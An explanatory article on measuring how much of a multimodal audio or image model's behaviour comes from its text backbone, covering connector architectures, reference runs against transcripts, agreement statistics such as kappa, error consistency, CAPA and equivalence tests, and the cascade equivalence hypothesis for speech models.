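# Measuring how much a multimodal model's behaviour comes from its text backbone

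## Text backbones and what it means to inherit behaviour from them

A multimodal model takes audio or images as well as text and answers in text. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a very large body of text, attach a component that processes sound or images, and train the combination further. The original language model is the text backbone. This approach was still dominant in July 2026, according to Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. Audio models most often use a backbone from Meta's Llama family or Alibaba's Qwen family, and their developers rarely justify the choice, as Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*.

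A text backbone can answer questions about music or geography before anyone connects a sound encoder to it. When the finished model answers a question about a recording, some of the answer may come from the sound and some from the earlier text training, and the answer alone does not show how much came from each. One way to estimate this is to give the backbone the same questions, with a transcript or caption in place of the sound or picture, and count how often the two models give the same answer.

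### From a spoken question to an answer

In an invented two-second recording, a host says to a guest, "You're leaving already?", in a tone of obvious relief. The recording comes with a written question, "How does the host feel about the guest going?", and four options: disappointed, relieved, angry and indifferent.

Most audio models start with much the same steps. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes them for Qwen2-Audio, an 8.2-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Software resamples the waveform to 16,000 samples a second, so this clip becomes 32,000 numbers. It then computes a mel-spectrogram, a grid of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, using 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart, which gives about 200 columns. A neural network called an encoder then turns the grid into a shorter sequence of vectors, each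 covering about 40 milliseconds, so the clip becomes roughly 50 vectors. Qwen2-Audio's encoder started as the one in OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper.

A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It works on embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words and pieces of words, so a connector has to turn the encoder's output into something the backbone can read in the same way. Ultravox, a family of open speech models from Fixie.ai, has a very simple connector. Its code in *ultravox_model.py* stacks neighbouring encoder frames and passes them through a few linear layers. SALMONN, an audio model from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, has a more elaborate connector called a Q-Former (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *SALMONN*). This is a small transformer in which a trainable query vector collects information from a window of 17 encoder frames, about a third of a second, and outputs a single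 vector. The host's remark would reach SALMONN's backbone as about six vectors. Neither connector writes out a transcript, so the relief in the host's voice could in principle reach the backbone.

The prompt for Ultravox contains a placeholder where the recording belongs. As Fixie.ai's *Model Card for Ultravox* explains, the software replaces it with the audio vectors, and the backbone receives one sequence made of both sound and words. From there it generates text as usual, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chu and colleagues write the probability that training maximises as

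$$P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \mathrm{Encoder}_\phi(a))$$

where $a$ is the audio, $x_t$ the next text token, $x_{<t}$ the text before it, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ the weights of the language model and the encoder. Without the encoder term, this is the objective of an ordinary text model. Image models follow the same plan, with a vision encoder that turns patches of the picture into vectors.

A cascade uses two separate systems. One turns the audio into text, and the other, a language model, receives only that text. If the first system is a speech recogniser, the language model gets the words "You're leaving already?" but not the relief in the speaker's voice. Lu and colleagues note that the intermediate text limits how well a cascade can do, but that text can contain more than a transcript. In their own cascade, a captioner also describes sound sources and speaking style, so a phrase like "sounds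 relieved" might reach the language model.

In return, a cascade needs no multimodal training, and anyone can read the text passed between its two parts. The project page for *Ultravox* advertises much faster responses than a recogniser and a language model in sequence can give, but *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) lists lower latency among the advantages of cascades. Which is faster probably depends on the recogniser and the hardware.

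### How far training alters the backbone

Some multimodal models keep the backbone frozen, meaning that none of its weights change during training. For the version of Ultravox built on Llama-3.1-8B, Fixie.ai trains the connector and fine-tunes the Whisper encoder but freezes the language model. The training target is the backbone's own output on text. According to the project page, a developer can later fine-tune the backbone and keep using the old connector. *Freeze-Omni*, another speech model, keeps its language model frozen so that its ability in speech matches the backbone's ability in text. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) also freezes its backbone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trains only the connector.

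If the backbone's weights are frozen, the model is guaranteed to treat text exactly as the backbone would. The guarantee is much weaker for audio, because the connector can produce vectors that correspond to no word, and training on text doesn't ensure how the backbone will respond to them.

SALMONN changes its backbone, Vicuna-13B, slightly. Tang and colleagues keep the original weights fixed and add low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to the query and value matrices in the attention layers. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + sBA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin trainable matrices and $s$ is a scaling factor. LoRA and the Q-Former together have about 33 million trainable parameters, or 0.24% of the model.

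The 0.24% figure does not measure how much the behaviour changes. After the first two stages of training, SALMONN sometimes ignored an unfamiliar instruction and responded as if asked for a familiar task such as speech recognition, so Tang and colleagues added a third stage to correct this. But the change is reversible, because setting $s$ to zero restores the original Vicuna.

Qwen2-Audio's language model starts from Qwen-7B, but both $\theta$ and $\phi$ in the formula above are trainable, and the model goes through pre-training, supervised fine-tuning on instructions and then optimisation on pairs of good and bad responses. Das (2026) notes in *Inherited Heads* that no text-only checkpoint of the resulting language model exists. Any comparison therefore has to use an ancestor or a relative, and published studies differ on which one to use.

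Models that learn from several modalities from the start are at the far end. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal pre-training as training a single model from scratch on mixed data. Wu and colleagues do this with text and images, using 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal ones. Their models use a single layer to map image patches to embeddings instead of a pretrained vision encoder. Such a model has no text backbone to compare it with. The nearest substitute is a sibling trained on the text alone, which Wu and colleagues use as a reference for their compute estimates. But a sibling shows what text training would have produced, which differs from what the multimodal model inherited.

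The word "native" does not reliably identify these models. In *Qwen3.8-Omni*, the Qwen Team (2026) calls its model natively multimodal, but the language part starts from the weights of an existing model, Qwen3.8-Next. The team freezes those weights while training the encoders to work with them, then trains every parameter on about 2.5 trillion tokens, of which 1.1 trillion are text. The model can therefore be compared with an ancestor, though a distant one. That ancestor may not be a pure text model either, since Qwen3.8-Next seems to have had its own vision encoder.

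*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) also uses the label "native" broadly. It includes any model that injects the encoders' features into a joint multimodal backbone, such as Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio. It keeps a separate category, early fusion, for models that map all modalities into one shared space from the outset. Even a model's architecture is not enough to tell how it was trained, since *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) trains both early-fusion and late-fusion designs from scratch.

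Outsiders often cannot tell whether a closed model was built from a text backbone. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) lists GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as early-fusion models, but its definition of early fusion covers heavy adaptation as well as training from scratch. Even if a text backbone exists, nobody outside the company can run it.

### Three reference runs

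Since weights are a poor guide, it helps to put the question in terms of behaviour: on which inputs would the backbone have given the same answer? Write $M$ for the multimodal model, $B$ for its text backbone, $a$ for the recording, $t$ for a text version of the recording and $q$ for the written question. $M$'s behaviour on an item is inherited if

$$M(a, q) = B(t, q).$$

This does not require the answer to be right or explain why the two coincide. It also depends on the choice of $t$. For speech, the natural choice is the exact words, but pictures have no natural choice because two careful captions of the same photograph can include different details, and a caption written with the question in mind may give away the answer.

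Researchers use several runs as a reference for $M(a, q)$, and it is easy to mistake one for another. For the host and the guest they look like this:

| Run | System | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, $B(q)$ | Text backbone | The written question and its four options |
| Backbone with transcript, $B(t, q)$ | Text backbone | "You're leaving already?" plus the question |
| Text twin, $M(t, q)$ | Multimodal model | "You're leaving already?" plus the question |
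| Ordinary run, $M(a, q)$ | Multimodal model | The recording plus the question |

Given only the question, the backbone has to guess from the wording and general knowledge. It might pick "disappointed" because hosts usually are when guests leave. If the multimodal model also picks "disappointed", the match may have nothing to do with the recording, including the words spoken in it. The question-only run is therefore a check on the test item, and Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*. They also give the multimodal model the question without the audio, which shows whether multimodal training has changed how well it guesses. They omit the audio rather than substitute a silent clip, because silence is still an input and can disturb the output. This method doesn't work when the recording contains the entire request, as with a voice assistant, because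 removing it leaves nothing to answer.

The definition uses the run in which the backbone receives a transcript. Suppose the backbone interprets "already" as regret here and again answers "disappointed". If the multimodal model also answers "disappointed", its answer is inherited, and wrong. If it answers "relieved", the tone of voice may have made the difference. But multimodal training may instead have changed how the model interprets the same words, or the transcript may contain a mistake if it came from a speech recogniser.

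If the transcript in this run comes from a speech recogniser, the run is a matched cascade, meaning that its language model is the backbone of the multimodal model under test. Comparing the cascade with the multimodal model is useful in practice because one could deploy either system. Using an exact transcript instead removes recognition errors from the comparison. Cuervo and colleagues, whose work Billa contrasts with his own, use the original text this way to measure what they call the text understanding gap. With either transcript, the language model must be the multimodal model's own backbone. In Billa's example, if a tester compares Qwen2-Audio with a cascade built on Qwen2.5-7B, any difference in results combines differences in how the two systems process audio with differences in how their language models reason.

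The text twin helps separate these causes. $M(a, q)$ and $M(t, q)$ differ only in the form of the input, while $M(t, q)$ and $B(t, q)$ differ only in the weights. For a frozen model like Ultravox, the second comparison sets the backbone against itself, because the text twin is the backbone when both get plain text with the same prompt and settings. Qwen2-Audio's joint training changed the weights, so a tester who substitutes the text twin for the backbone will miss any effect of that training on how the model handles text.

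If the written question were instead "Is the guest arriving or leaving?", the transcript would be enough to answer it. Billa calls this a text-sufficient task. A competent backbone given the transcript would answer "leaving", and so would any multimodal model that recovers the words. Their agreement is therefore no evidence about whether the multimodal model can also detect relief.

### What depends on the answer

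These measurements are most directly useful for choosing a system. If a multimodal model and its matched cascade give the same answers on the requests a company receives, the company can choose on cost, speed and ease of maintenance, and a cascade lets it upgrade the recogniser and the language model separately. If the requests depend on emotion, sarcasm or background sounds, a bare transcript leaves out information needed to answer them. The company then needs a richer caption or a model that takes the audio directly, and it should check that the model uses the audio.

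Benchmark scores are also hard to interpret without this information. Lu and colleagues observe that the usual audio benchmarks don't separate the quality of the encoder, the coverage of the training data and the knowledge already in the language model. A developer who swaps in a newer backbone may therefore see the score rise even if the system is no better at processing sound.

A developer may have checked in text that a model refuses dangerous requests, or that its medical answers are sound, and want to assume the same for spoken or photographed requests. If the tests predate multimodal training, the relevant comparison is between $B(t, q)$ and $M(a, q)$. If the developer ran them on the finished model in text, it is between the model and its text twin. Developers do not seem to assume that results transfer. *Qwen3.8-Omni* reports that spoken queries remain harder for the model than written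 ones, and the model's reinforcement learning rewards consistency across input types.

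## How agreement between two models' answers is scored

Suppose a tester gives a multimodal model 1,000 recordings, each with a four-option question, and gives the text backbone the same questions with transcripts of the recordings. Both systems score 80%. Both are right on 740 items, only the multimodal model is right on 60, only the backbone is right on another 60, and both are wrong on 140. They pick the same wrong option on 110 of those 140 items and different wrong options on the other 30.

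From these invented counts, the usual measures give quite different results:

| Measure | What counts as agreement | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 850 identical answers | None subtracted | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 850 identical answers | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Error consistency | 880 items both right or both wrong | 0.68 | 0.625 |
| CAPA with hard answers | 850 identical answers | 0.653 | 0.57 |
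| Same-wrong-answer rate | 110 of the 140 shared failures | None subtracted (0.33 for uniform guessing) | 0.79 |
| McNemar's test | Nothing (it compares 60 with 60) | Does not apply | No difference found |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The measures differ in which items they cover, whether two different wrong answers count as agreement, and how much agreement they attribute to chance.

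### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two systems give the same answer, here (740 + 110)/1,000 = 0.85. Computing it requires no answer key, so it works on unlabelled recordings. But it also rises with accuracy. Two systems that each score 95% must agree on at least 90% of the items, however different their mistakes are.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which compares compressed language models with the originals, counts "flips" instead, meaning answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The example has 120 flips, or 12% of items, although 150 answers differ. On the other 30, the two systems give different wrong answers.

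Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two systems would reach if each kept its own answer frequencies but paid no attention to the questions:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k P_1(k)\,P_2(k)$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement and $P_i(k)$ is the share of items on which system $i$ chooses label $k$. If both systems use the four labels equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25 and kappa is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

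*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa using a model in which one system copies the other's answer with some probability and otherwise draws a label at random from the same frequencies. Kappa equals the probability of copying, so 0.80 is the value that copying four answers in five would produce. Kappa measures the amount of agreement but not its cause, since both systems may have found the right answer independently.

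Accuracy accounts for much of the 0.80. If two systems each answer 80% of four-option items correctly and their errors are unrelated, they agree on about 65% of the items, which gives a kappa of 0.54.

Kappa also depends on how often each label comes up. This matters little on a multiple-choice test with options in random order, where option B on one question has no connection with option B on the next. It matters more for fixed categories such as emotions. Suppose both systems call 70% of clips neutral and divide the rest equally among three other emotions. Chance agreement rises to 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52, and the same raw agreement of 0.85 now gives a kappa of 0.69. The drop is reasonable because two systems that nearly always answer "neutral" will often match by luck. But it means that a lower kappa on an emotion test than on a quiz may be partly due to the label frequencies. Publishing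 these frequencies and the raw agreement beside kappa lets a reader check.

If both models choose the same single label for every item, observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the kappa formula becomes 0/0. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) record kappa as 0 for such a pair, although the two models never disagree.

### Agreement about mistakes

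Since two good systems agree mostly by being right, several measures look at their errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare image classifiers with people. They replace every answer with "right" or "wrong" and then compute kappa on those two labels:

$$k = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

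where $c_{obs}$ is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies. In the example $c_{obs}$ is 0.88 and $c_{exp}$ is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so error consistency is 0.20/0.32 = 0.625. Two 80% systems with unrelated errors would now score about 0 instead of 0.54.

Error consistency has the drawback of treating all wrong answers as the same. It would still be 0.625 if the two systems had chosen different wrong options on all 140 shared failures.

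Error consistency also can't reach 1 when the two systems' accuracies differ. Suppose the multimodal model often misrecognises the audio and scores 60% while the backbone stays at 80%. Even if the multimodal model fails every item the backbone fails, $c_{obs}$ can't exceed 0.80, and error consistency can't exceed 0.55. If one system is perfect, the score is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low error consistency that Geirhos and colleagues found between people and image models at least partly to such gaps in accuracy. Klein and colleagues recommend test items on which accuracy is around 75%, and no higher than 90%.

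The same-wrong-answer rate takes into account which wrong answer each system chose. It is the share of questions both systems get wrong on which they choose the same option, here 110/140 = 0.79. If both guessed uniformly among three wrong options, the rate would be 0.33. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline for one leaderboard, and 0.127 for another on which most questions have ten options.

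Uniform guessing is too low a baseline, though, because question writers try to make wrong options attractive. On the legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that fail a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a rate of 0.79 there would be below average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore estimates the baseline separately for each question, from how often other models' wrong answers coincide.

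Tieman and Markou also include items that only one system fails in the denominator, which in the example gives 110/260 = 0.42 before any correction for chance. Papers can therefore report 0.79 and 0.42 for the same answers, so readers have to check the denominator. Leaving those items out has a drawback too, because two systems that share only two failures get a perfect same-wrong-answer rate if they choose the same option both times. On two-option tasks the rate is always 1, and Billa omits it for a binary sentiment test.

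CAPA, which Goel and colleagues propose, combines the two ideas. It corrects for accuracy as error consistency does, but two different wrong answers count as disagreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{obs} - c^p_{exp}}{1 - c^p_{exp}}$$

$$c^p_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c^p_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_x \frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

$D$ is the set of items, $O(x)$ the options for item $x$, $p_i(o)$ the probability that system $i$ gives to option $o$, and $\bar p_i$ its average probability on the correct option. With hard answers, the chosen option gets probability 1 and the others get 0, so $c^p_{obs}$ is raw agreement and $\bar p_i$ is accuracy. In the example, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, and CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653)/0.347 = 0.57. If the two systems had chosen different wrong options on all 140 items they both failed,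 CAPA would fall to 0.25. With only two options, CAPA on hard answers equals error consistency.

From the same 850 identical answers, CAPA gives 0.57 and kappa gives 0.80, only because they use different values for chance agreement. CAPA uses 0.653, the agreement expected from two unrelated systems of this accuracy, while kappa uses 0.25, the agreement expected from two systems that pick labels blindly. CAPA's baseline seems more useful for measuring inheritance from a backbone, because nobody doubts that both systems can answer questions.

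### Using the models' probabilities

A hard answer does not show how close the decision was. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models choosing between two options, where one assigns them probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and the other assigns 0.51 and 0.49. Their answers differ although both models are nearly indifferent. A model that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 gives the same answer as one that assigns 0.51 and 0.49, but with much more confidence.

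CAPA can use such probabilities directly, in which case $c^p_{obs}$ is the chance of a match if each model drew its answer at random from its own distribution. Goel and colleagues prove that this score is always below 1, even for identical models, and it can be far lower. For example, if two copies of one model put 0.7 on the right option and 0.1 on each of the three others, on every item, observed agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, chance agreement is also 0.52, and CAPA is 0. A tester who uses the probability version should first compute the backbone's score with itself.

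Divergences compare the two distributions without imagining any draws. The two most common are total variation and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_o |p_1(o) - p_2(o)|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_o p_1(o)\log\frac{p_1(o)}{p_2(o)}$$

Both measures are 0 for identical distributions, but the size of a nonzero value doesn't show whether the answer changed. In Goel and colleagues' examples, total variation is 0.02 for the nearly indifferent pair, whose answers differ, and 0.48 for the pair that gives the same answer with different confidence.

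Over many items the two do correlate. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured how often the most likely next token differed between 19 open models and 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of them, with both models reading the same preceding text at every position. She calls this a flip too, though it doesn't depend on whether either token is right. The rate of changed tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. KL was much harder to convert into a rate of changed tokens, because the rate grew roughly with the square root of KL, multiplied by a factor that varied fourfold across models and kinds of text.

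The square root is needed because a small shift in the model's scores changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to the shift, while KL grows with the square of the shift. Averaging KL over tokens before taking the root lets a few tokens with large divergences distort the result. If a study of a multimodal model and its backbone reports only one divergence, total variation is probably the better choice. But Felicio's copies all had the same input as the original. A model given a recording may move further from its backbone than compression moves a text model, so the ratio may not stay near 1.

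No divergence uses the answer key. Goel and colleagues point out that two accurate models tend to have a low divergence simply because both put most of their probability on the right option. Calculating a divergence also requires the models' probabilities, which the developers of closed models may not provide.

### McNemar's test and equivalence

McNemar's test looks for a difference in accuracy between two systems that answered the same items. Only the items that exactly one system gets right matter. If the multimodal model alone is right on $b$ items and the backbone alone on $c$, the statistic is

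$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

which approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom when the true accuracies are equal. In the example $b$ and $c$ are both 60, so the statistic is 0.

This result is not evidence that the systems give the same answers. Suppose they had never failed on the same item, with both right on 600 items and each alone right on another 200. Both would still score 80% and the statistic would still be 0, but raw agreement would be 0.60 and error consistency −0.25. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar real case, comparing Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with a version compressed to 8-bit numbers on 25,282 benchmark items. Compression changed 8.7% of the answers, about 2,200, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, yet accuracy changed by only 0.04 percentage points and the test detected no loss.

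A non-significant result also does not show that the accuracies are equal, because the test may have too few items to detect a difference. If exactly one of the two systems is right on 120 items, the difference is significant at the 5% level only when the split is at least 71 to 49, a gap of 2.2 points in accuracy.

Billa's study of speech models compares Ultravox with its matched cascade on a five-option commonsense test. He reports a non-significant McNemar result (p = 0.29) and concludes that the two make errors at statistically indistinguishable rates. That wording is accurate, but the result does not show that they are equally accurate. Kappa for the same pair is 0.78, which would mean different answers on around 18% of the questions if both use the options equally. Billa also corrects his p-values for the number of tests. This is sensible when claiming that systems differ, but it makes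 a finding of "no difference" more likely, so it offers no protection when claiming equivalence.

Showing that two models are equally accurate requires an equivalence test. The tester first declares a margin $m$, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), must reject both the hypothesis that the difference is $+m$ or more and the hypothesis that it is $-m$ or less, each at the 5% level. This amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-m$ and $+m$.

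In the example, the 90% interval is ±1.8 points, so the systems pass the equivalence test at a margin of 2 points but fail at 1 point. With a split of 65 to 55, the interval would run from −0.8 to 2.8 points. McNemar's test would still show no significant difference, but the systems would also fail the equivalence test at 2 points, so 1,000 items would be too few to tell whether they are equivalent at that margin.

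Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a standard formula for the number of items to plan for when the true difference is zero:

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of items that exactly one system gets right, and the two $z$ values are 1.645 and 0.842. With $p_d$ at 0.12 and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 1,855 items. The chance of passing with that many items is about 60%, not the 80% Singh states, because both one-sided tests have to reject. To reach 80%, the second $z$ value should be 1.282, which raises the requirement to about 2,570 items. With 1,000 items, two equally accurate systems would pass only about one time in seven, so the exact tie in the example was lucky. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of items needed.

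The choice of margin can determine whether two conditions count as equivalent. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, 3 of 15 pairs of conditions are equivalent with a margin of 5 points, and all 15 are with a margin of 10. The margin therefore has to be set before the data are collected. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found no declared margin for any of them. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of medical image classifiers, also reports the smallest margin at which its test would pass (1.8 points in its example), so readers can apply their own standard.

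A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on Korean and English versions of the same puzzles. For four of the models, the difference is significant under McNemar's test but is at most 4.8 points, within the declared margin of 10.

But passing an equivalence test shows only that two models have similar accuracy. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its baseline had identical accuracy, and in 128 of them the two models got different items right. A claim that two models give the same answers needs a limit on the share of answers that may differ. In the example that share is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 17%, so the claim would fail under any strict limit.

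### How precise a score is

McNemar's test and TOST have formulas for their uncertainty. Uncertainty for the other measures is usually estimated with the bootstrap. The tester draws 1,000 items from the original 1,000 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps both systems' answers to each drawn item together. The tester then computes the score on this new set and repeats the process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) finds this percentile version the most robust of the methods it compares.

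In the example, the intervals are roughly 0.77 to 0.83 for kappa, 0.56 to 0.69 for error consistency and 0.51 to 0.62 for CAPA. The interval for the same-wrong-answer rate, which is computed from only 140 items, is 0.72 to 0.85. Klein and colleagues found that the interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and they recommend using at least 1,000. When they added intervals to the behavioural scores in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks image models by their similarity to the brain, any of the top ten models could have been in second place.

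Researchers often need to know whether one agreement score is higher than another, for instance whether the multimodal model agrees more with its own backbone than with a different language model. The two scores share items, so comparing their separate intervals discards information. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) shows a better method for classification scores, which is to use the same resampled items for every system, take the difference within each resample, and form the interval from those differences.

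For speech tests, Billa has several synthetic voices read the text of his text-sufficient tasks. Recordings of the same question are not independent, so a bootstrap that treats them as if they were will give confidence intervals that are too narrow. It is safer to resample questions, keeping all the recordings of each question together.

### What to compare a score with

Even a precise score is hard to interpret alone, because 1 is not a realistic maximum and 0 is not a realistic minimum.

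A language model's answers can change when the same test is repeated. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct twice with identical settings and no random sampling, and 1.3% of the items changed between right and wrong because of rounding errors. Different software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. With mild random sampling (a temperature of 0.3), about 20% of items changed on one benchmark. If a multimodal model differs from its backbone on 15% of answers, that is much more than rounding errors would cause, but if both models sample their answers, two runs of the backbone might differ by as much.

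The upper reference point is therefore the backbone's agreement with itself under the same settings as the main comparison. A tester can measure it by running the backbone twice on the same transcript. If the systems sample their answers, several runs are better. Tieman and Markou run each model five times and compare every run of one with every run of the other, which gives up to 25 pairings per item.

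Another option is to change the transcript. Billa gives one language model transcripts from a large and a small version of Whisper, and kappa between the two cascades is 0.93 to 0.98 on text-sufficient tasks. This suits speech better than a plain rerun, because a multimodal model may also mishear words, and a fair ceiling should allow for that. However, both cascades use Qwen2.5-7B, which is not the backbone of any open model he tests. For Ultravox, giving two transcripts to Llama-3.1-8B would have been a closer reference.

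The lower reference point is the multimodal model's agreement with an unrelated language model that reads the same transcript. Error consistency and CAPA need this reference point even though their formulas subtract chance agreement, because they assume that each system's errors fall evenly across the items, and real tests mix easy and hard questions. Suppose 800 items are easy and 200 are hard, and two systems each get 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right, but their errors are otherwise unrelated. Both score 80%. They fail together on about 130 items, nearly all of them hard, and their error consistency is 0.56. The 0.625 in the worked example is only slightly higher than this value, which comes from shared difficulty alone.

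An unrelated model controls for this because it faces the same hard questions and the same tempting wrong options. It should also have about the same accuracy as the backbone, or the comparison will partly measure accuracy again. In Kim and colleagues' data, the average pair of models on one leaderboard has a same-wrong-answer rate of 0.60, while a Llama vision model and a related Llama text model have a rate of 0.97. The questions are all text, so the 0.97 reflects how the vision model handles text, not pictures.

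Using several unrelated models is safer than using one. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection.

With both reference points a tester can place the main score between them:

$$\frac{S(M,B) - S_{low}}{S_{high} - S_{low}}$$

where $S(M,B)$ is the score for the multimodal model and its backbone. Suppose the backbone agrees with itself on 97% of answers across two transcripts, and the multimodal model agrees with unrelated models of similar accuracy on 78%. The raw agreement of 0.85 is then 0.07/0.19, or a little over a third of the way up. With a lower reference of 0.65, it would be almost two thirds of the way. The position can shift a lot when the reference points are close together, so it needs a bootstrap interval of its own.

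### Answers in free text

Nearly all of this assumes a short list of possible answers. When a model writes freely, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer but different strings. Billa leaves his open-ended trivia questions out of the agreement analysis for this reason.

The simplest solution is to turn the task into one with fixed answers. A trivia question can be made multiple choice, and a person or a program can label each reply to a dangerous request as a refusal or not. The same formulas then apply, but offering options may change how a model behaves, and a label discards everything else in the reply.

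For short answers, a tester can extract the final name or number and look for an exact match. Goel and colleagues adapt CAPA to this case. They assume that two unrelated systems never give the same wrong answer by chance, since the possible wrong answers are practically unlimited, so chance agreement is the product of the accuracies. With the counts from the worked example, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.58. If a multimodal model and its backbone format their replies differently, a poor extraction rule could make them appear to disagree when they don't. Singh changed only the rule for finding the answer in one model's output on a mathematics benchmark, and its measured accuracy went from 0.232 to 0.566.

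A language model can judge whether two replies mean the same thing. Using a judge instead of strict matching can change the results substantially. In *MisconceptDialogue*, 949 of 2,250 tutoring dialogues fail under strict matching and pass under a judge, and 67 do the reverse. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Their judges marked answers as right or wrong, so it isn't clear how far this bias applies when judging whether two replies mean the same thing. Still, a judge built on the backbone under test would be a poor choice. Comparing the judge's decisions with a sample of human decisions would show how reliable it is.

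Similarity scores avoid the yes-or-no decision. Tieman and Markou turn replies into vectors with an embedding model and measure the angle between them. They also use normalised compression distance, which is small when a program can compress two texts together much better than separately:

$$\mathrm{NCD} = \frac{L_{both} - L_{short}}{L_{long}}$$

where $L_{short}$ and $L_{long}$ are the smaller and the larger of the two texts' compressed lengths, and $L_{both}$ is the compressed length of one text followed by the other. Both methods can compare long replies, but neither is designed to check the answer. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would look very similar to both. They are better suited to comparing style and overall content.

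A tester with access to both models' probabilities can compare their token choices instead of two finished texts. The tester has the backbone write a reply from the transcript, then feeds that reply one token at a time to the multimodal model, which is also given the recording. At each position the tester checks whether both models give the same next token the highest probability, as Felicio does for compressed models. This works only if the models share a vocabulary, which a multimodal model usually inherits from its backbone. Because both models are compared on the same reply, an early disagreement doesn't change everything after it, as it would if each model wrote its own. Someone still has to read some of the disagreements, since a changed token may be a harmless synonym or the "not" that reverses the answer.

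## Speech models compared with a transcript fed to the same backbone

In February 2026 Billa tested whether speech models do more than a speech recogniser followed by a language model. His cascade equivalence hypothesis is that on text-sufficient tasks, where a transcript contains enough information to answer, a speech model in effect transcribes the speech and then answers as a text model would. He called the two kinds of system "behaviorally and mechanistically equivalent" on such tasks in the abstract of the first version. He dropped that phrase from the revised abstract, which concludes that current speech models are expensive cascades in most deployed uses.

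### Acoustic surplus

The hypothesis rests on an argument about information. With the question held fixed throughout, the mutual information $I(A;Y)$ measures, in bits, how much the audio $A$ reduces uncertainty about the correct answer $Y$. The acoustic surplus, $I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$, is the part of this reduction that the transcript $T$ cannot provide.

The chain rule for mutual information splits what the audio and the transcript jointly reveal about the answer in two ways:

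$$I(A,T;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(A;Y\mid T) = I(A;Y) + I(T;Y\mid A)$$

A recogniser computes the transcript from the audio alone, so the transcript has nothing to add for anyone who already has the audio. The last term is therefore zero, which leaves

$$I(A;Y) - I(T;Y) = I(A;Y\mid T)$$

The surplus is therefore what the audio reveals about the answer beyond what the transcript does, and it can't be negative. In the example of the host and the guest, suppose the words "You're leaving already?" rule out two of the four emotions and leave "relieved" and "disappointed" equally likely, and the tone of voice settles which is correct. The surplus is then one bit. If the question is instead whether the guest is arriving or leaving, the surplus is zero.

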